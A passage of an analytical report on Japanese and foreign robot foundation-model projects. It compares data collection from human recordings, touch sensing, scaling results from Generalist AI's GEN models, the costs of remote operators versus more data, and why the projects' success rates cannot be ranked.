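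### Recording people instead of robots

Generalist AI reached this scale by pretraining its models on recordings of people who wear low-cost devices while they work. It adds robot data only when it adapts a model to a task. Its data therefore costs less per hour to collect than AIRoA's, most of which required a robot and an operator.

KDDI, a telecommunications company, has chosen a similar method. Staff at a Lawson convenience store in Tokyo will wear lightweight glasses that record what they look at and how they reach for products, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI wins Japanese govt backing for retail and logistics robot AI*. Software will then extract their hand movements and convert them into movements of the robot's joints. KDDI expects to save on equipment and labour because the staff need no special skill and can keep doing their normal work. However, the glasses cannot record how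 hard a hand squeezes.

To teach its robot, MW records people's movements through a device they wear, which allows only movements within the robot's range. Muso Action and Mercari use handheld grippers, as SB Intuitions will for part of its data.

AIRoA tested how well a robot model can learn from recordings people make with a handheld gripper. On 6 November, it released AIRoA-0, a model for two-armed robots (AIRoA, 2026). The developers started from the published weights of π0.5 and trained the model further on 16,151 hours of recordings made with a gripper called YUBI. They used no remote-controlled robots and no reinforcement learning. AIRoA-0 succeeded in 78% of attempts on ten tasks, including folding towels and replacing parts of a robot vacuum cleaner. The best of four other models, fine-tuned on the same task data, succeeded in 27%.

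This is encouraging for SB Intuitions because it suggests that recordings made without robots can teach robots two-armed work. But the comparison probably favors AIRoA-0, because its test robots used YUBI grippers and their wrist cameras, which gave them a similar view of the work to that of the people in its training data. AIRoA also made only 15 attempts at each task, so a single failure changes a task's score by almost seven percentage points.

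SB Intuitions could build on AIRoA-0, because AIRoA has published the weights and fine-tuning takes less than four hours on eight processors. The model outputs gripper positions instead of joint angles, and AIRoA has run it on four kinds of robot. That would suit a company that has not yet chosen its arms, although it would have to fit them with YUBI grippers. The government also plans to release a test version of AIRoA's domestic model as open source around June 2027, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*.

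### Touch and force

Six of the other twelve developers plan to train their models on touch or force as well as images. SB Intuitions mentions only recordings from robots and handheld cameras.

ugo wants to collect about 300,000 recordings on its own production line, each combining touch, posture, colour and depth video, and information about the task. Highlanders is developing a model that estimates and predicts contact forces, slipping and loss of balance while a humanoid lines up car parts. A camera often cannot show these things because the gripper hides the point of contact.

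Touch sensing matters for SB Intuitions' failure monitor as well as for the robot's movements. When a cable starts to slip, a touch sensor in the gripper may detect it before the cable has moved far enough to show in an image, which would give the monitor more time to stop the arms. SB Intuitions could add such sensors when it chooses its hardware, but recordings made before then would contain no touch data to train on.

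The Kawasaki group plans to record 18,000 hours of touch data in factories and expects to keep about 5,000. It says this yield of about 30% is lower than for ordinary VLA data because touch data are difficult to handle and the methods are still unsettled. Its tasks include soft objects and connectors, both close to SB Intuitions' work. The group intends to sell the dataset in parts, and SB Intuitions might find it cheaper to buy one than to record everything itself.

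Muso Action hopes to use force sensors only during training. It will collect data with a full set of sensors, then fine-tune in two stages to get a lighter model that needs only an overhead camera and wrist cameras. If this works, customers will not have to buy or maintain the extra sensors, but the robot may still miss a weak grip that does not show on camera.

### Fixed rules and human supervisors

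Muso Action also uses fixed rules for the robot's routine motions and an AI model to determine how to grasp unfamiliar products. The company expects this to halve the use of graphics processors while the robot works. Yaskawa and Neuromeka similarly divided their cable work between rules and AI.

Other developers keep people in charge of several machines at once. XNOVA, a start-up in Kyoto, wants one skilled builder to direct a team of robots that drive screws and drill holes. XNOVA (2026) names the toolmaker Hilti as a technical partner. Under FastLabel's plan for power plants, remote staff would respond first to a problem by giving the robot spoken or written commands or by steering it. Neither company has published how many robots one person should handle, so SB Intuitions cannot check its own plan against theirs.

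Specialists now have to draw the maps for an indoor robot and mark where it may not go. Preferred Networks and Preferred Robotics plan to let AI and ordinary site staff do at least 90% of this work, after collecting images from more than 50 workplaces. SB Intuitions likewise hopes to reduce the engineering work at each new site.

### How performance grows with data

Generalist AI has published some of the most detailed evidence that robots improve with data. For GEN-0, its researchers pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on the same 16 sets of tasks and measured how far their predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error followed a power law,

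*L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub> / *D*)<sup>α</sup>

where *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and α are constants for a given set of tasks. If α were 0.2, doubling the data would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as much data. A developer can use such a curve to estimate what a larger dataset will achieve before paying for it. The curve also implies that each further improvement costs more than the last.

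The researchers also ran blind tests on real robots, because a smaller prediction error does not guarantee better performance. Success rates rose with the amount of pretraining. The best results, up to 99%, came from models trained on all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of recordings of the target tasks. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. This is a problem for developers who want a small model that saves power or reacts quickly.

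Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets and concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. In one case, a model trained on a mixture of two kinds of recording predicted movements less accurately than models trained on either kind alone, but did better on a measure of how close its predictions stayed to plausible movements. Generalist AI suggests that such models can be better starting points for reinforcement learning. SB Intuitions plans to use reinforcement learning later, so it shouldn't select its recordings by prediction error alone.

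Results improved sharply with GEN-1 in April 2026. The table gives success rates for three tasks after fine-tuning, which for GEN-1 used only about an hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. These are the strongest published results for work like SB Intuitions' packing. But Generalist AI chose which tasks to show, and it concedes that other tasks did not reach 99% and that some jobs need a higher rate. Besides using more data, the company added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise in the average from 64% to 99% came from the additional recordings.

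The latest evidence on how much a robot must learn at a new site comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026. It reports that a model succeeded in 59% of attempts at new tasks after seeing one demonstration, without any training on them. With five minutes of data per task, the model reached 83%. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar, and Generalist AI calls the success rates modest. Still, 83% is above SB Intuitions' 80% target for its model alone, and five minutes is less than 1% of the ten hours of data collected for the bag-packing robot at Siemens. Generalist AI does not yet see where the improvement will level off.

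Other developers also report improvements. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes predictable gains for a model trained on more than a million recordings. Ultra reported in an account for Physical Intelligence that its packing robots' throughput and reliability improved significantly with each generation of model from π0 to π0.6.

XNOVA's project could add independent evidence from Japan. XNOVA will train its power-tool model on increasing amounts of data and measure the improvement. It has 3,000 hours of data in total, so it might test amounts from 300 to 3,000 hours. Predicting the effect of Atom's 150,000 hours would require extrapolating from those results to 50 times as much data.

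### More data or more human help

Telexistence believes that general VLA models stop improving on unfamiliar tasks and rare events because developers lack data from real workplaces. It plans to build copies of real shops and warehouses and record data there before customers install its robots. If the dataset covers enough unusual cases, the robot should handle most of them itself, so the customer will not have to pay for downtime or an operator in those cases.

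SB Intuitions thinks eliminating the last few percentage points of failure takes too much data. Atom's targets illustrate the problem, although they are plans and not measurements. Atom expects a failure rate of 25% on familiar tasks with 10,000 hours of data and 10% with 150,000. If that trend continued, it would need about 1.2 million hours to reach 5% and about 135 million to reach 1%.

Collecting enough examples of a rare failure to train a model can take a long time. Suppose a cable gets caught in a particular way once in 10,000 attempts, and the model needs 50 examples to learn what to do. The developer would have to record 500,000 attempts, which would take more than 8,000 hours at one a minute, and a factory may have dozens of such problems. An operator could probably free the cable the first time it got caught.

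The argument is weaker if developers can produce the examples deliberately. AIRoA plans to use mock rooms to recreate difficult cases from its household robots, so that staff can repeat them many times. A well-trained model may also handle some situations that were not in its training data. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's gripper, the robot sometimes put it down and picked it up again, and sometimes used its other hand.

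GEN-1.5 raises a more serious difficulty for SB Intuitions. In Generalist AI's results, heavy spending on pretraining makes installation cheap, because the developer pays for the large dataset once and each new customer needs only a few recordings. SB Intuitions presents heavy spending on data and cheap installation as alternatives. It could still benefit by fine-tuning someone else's model if it can get one on acceptable terms.

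Whether to hire remote operators or record more data depends largely on how many robots share the cost. Suppose, with invented prices, that an hour of recording costs 5,000 yen and an operator who serves four lines costs 3,000 yen an hour. Remote help then costs 3 million yen a year for a line that runs 4,000 hours. Another 100,000 hours of data would cost 500 million yen. Even if that data removed all need for remote help, recovering its cost would take about 167 line-years, for example 33 lines over five years. At these prices, recording more data makes financial sense for a company with a thousand lines, but a company with ten would do better to hire operators.

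The developers' plans differ less than their arguments do. SB Intuitions is collecting as much data in its first year as Atom. Atom will measure how often people have to intervene, so it expects its robots to need some help. AIRoA's household project starts with remote control, moves gradually towards autonomy and records the operators' interventions for training.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

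SB Intuitions' 95% target is the highest of the 13 projects, but it includes tasks completed with remote assistance. Its target for the model alone is 80%, which is below the 90% that Atom, MW and FastLabel are aiming for and above ugo's 70%. Even this ranking means little, because the jobs differ so much. ugo's robot has to fit parts together, while some of FastLabel's inspection tasks may involve little more than opening a door.

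Success rates depend on the test conditions as much as on the job. Atom will use its own benchmark, and it expects the same model to score 15 points lower in new surroundings than in familiar ones. MW designs the homes its robot works in and runs it only when nobody is in the way. SB Intuitions will measure its 95% success target in a laboratory copy of a factory. It is also the only winner with a published target for speed relative to a human worker, which matters because a robot with no time limit can reach a higher success rate.

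A success rate based on few attempts can also mislead. A robot that succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts would score 90%, but its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 79% to 96%. None of the project summaries specifies how many attempts the developers will make, or whether a person may straighten the objects between attempts.

Hanai notes that researchers mostly compare models in simulation, because tests on real robots are expensive and hard to repeat. He also warns that a general model loses much of its value if every new site needs a costly test. His group at AIST is preparing a benchmark with tasks and measures that industry has asked for. If SB Intuitions, ugo and Highlanders all ran it without human help, manufacturers could at least compare the models. To work out what each robot costs to run, they would still need to know how often people have to help it and for how long.
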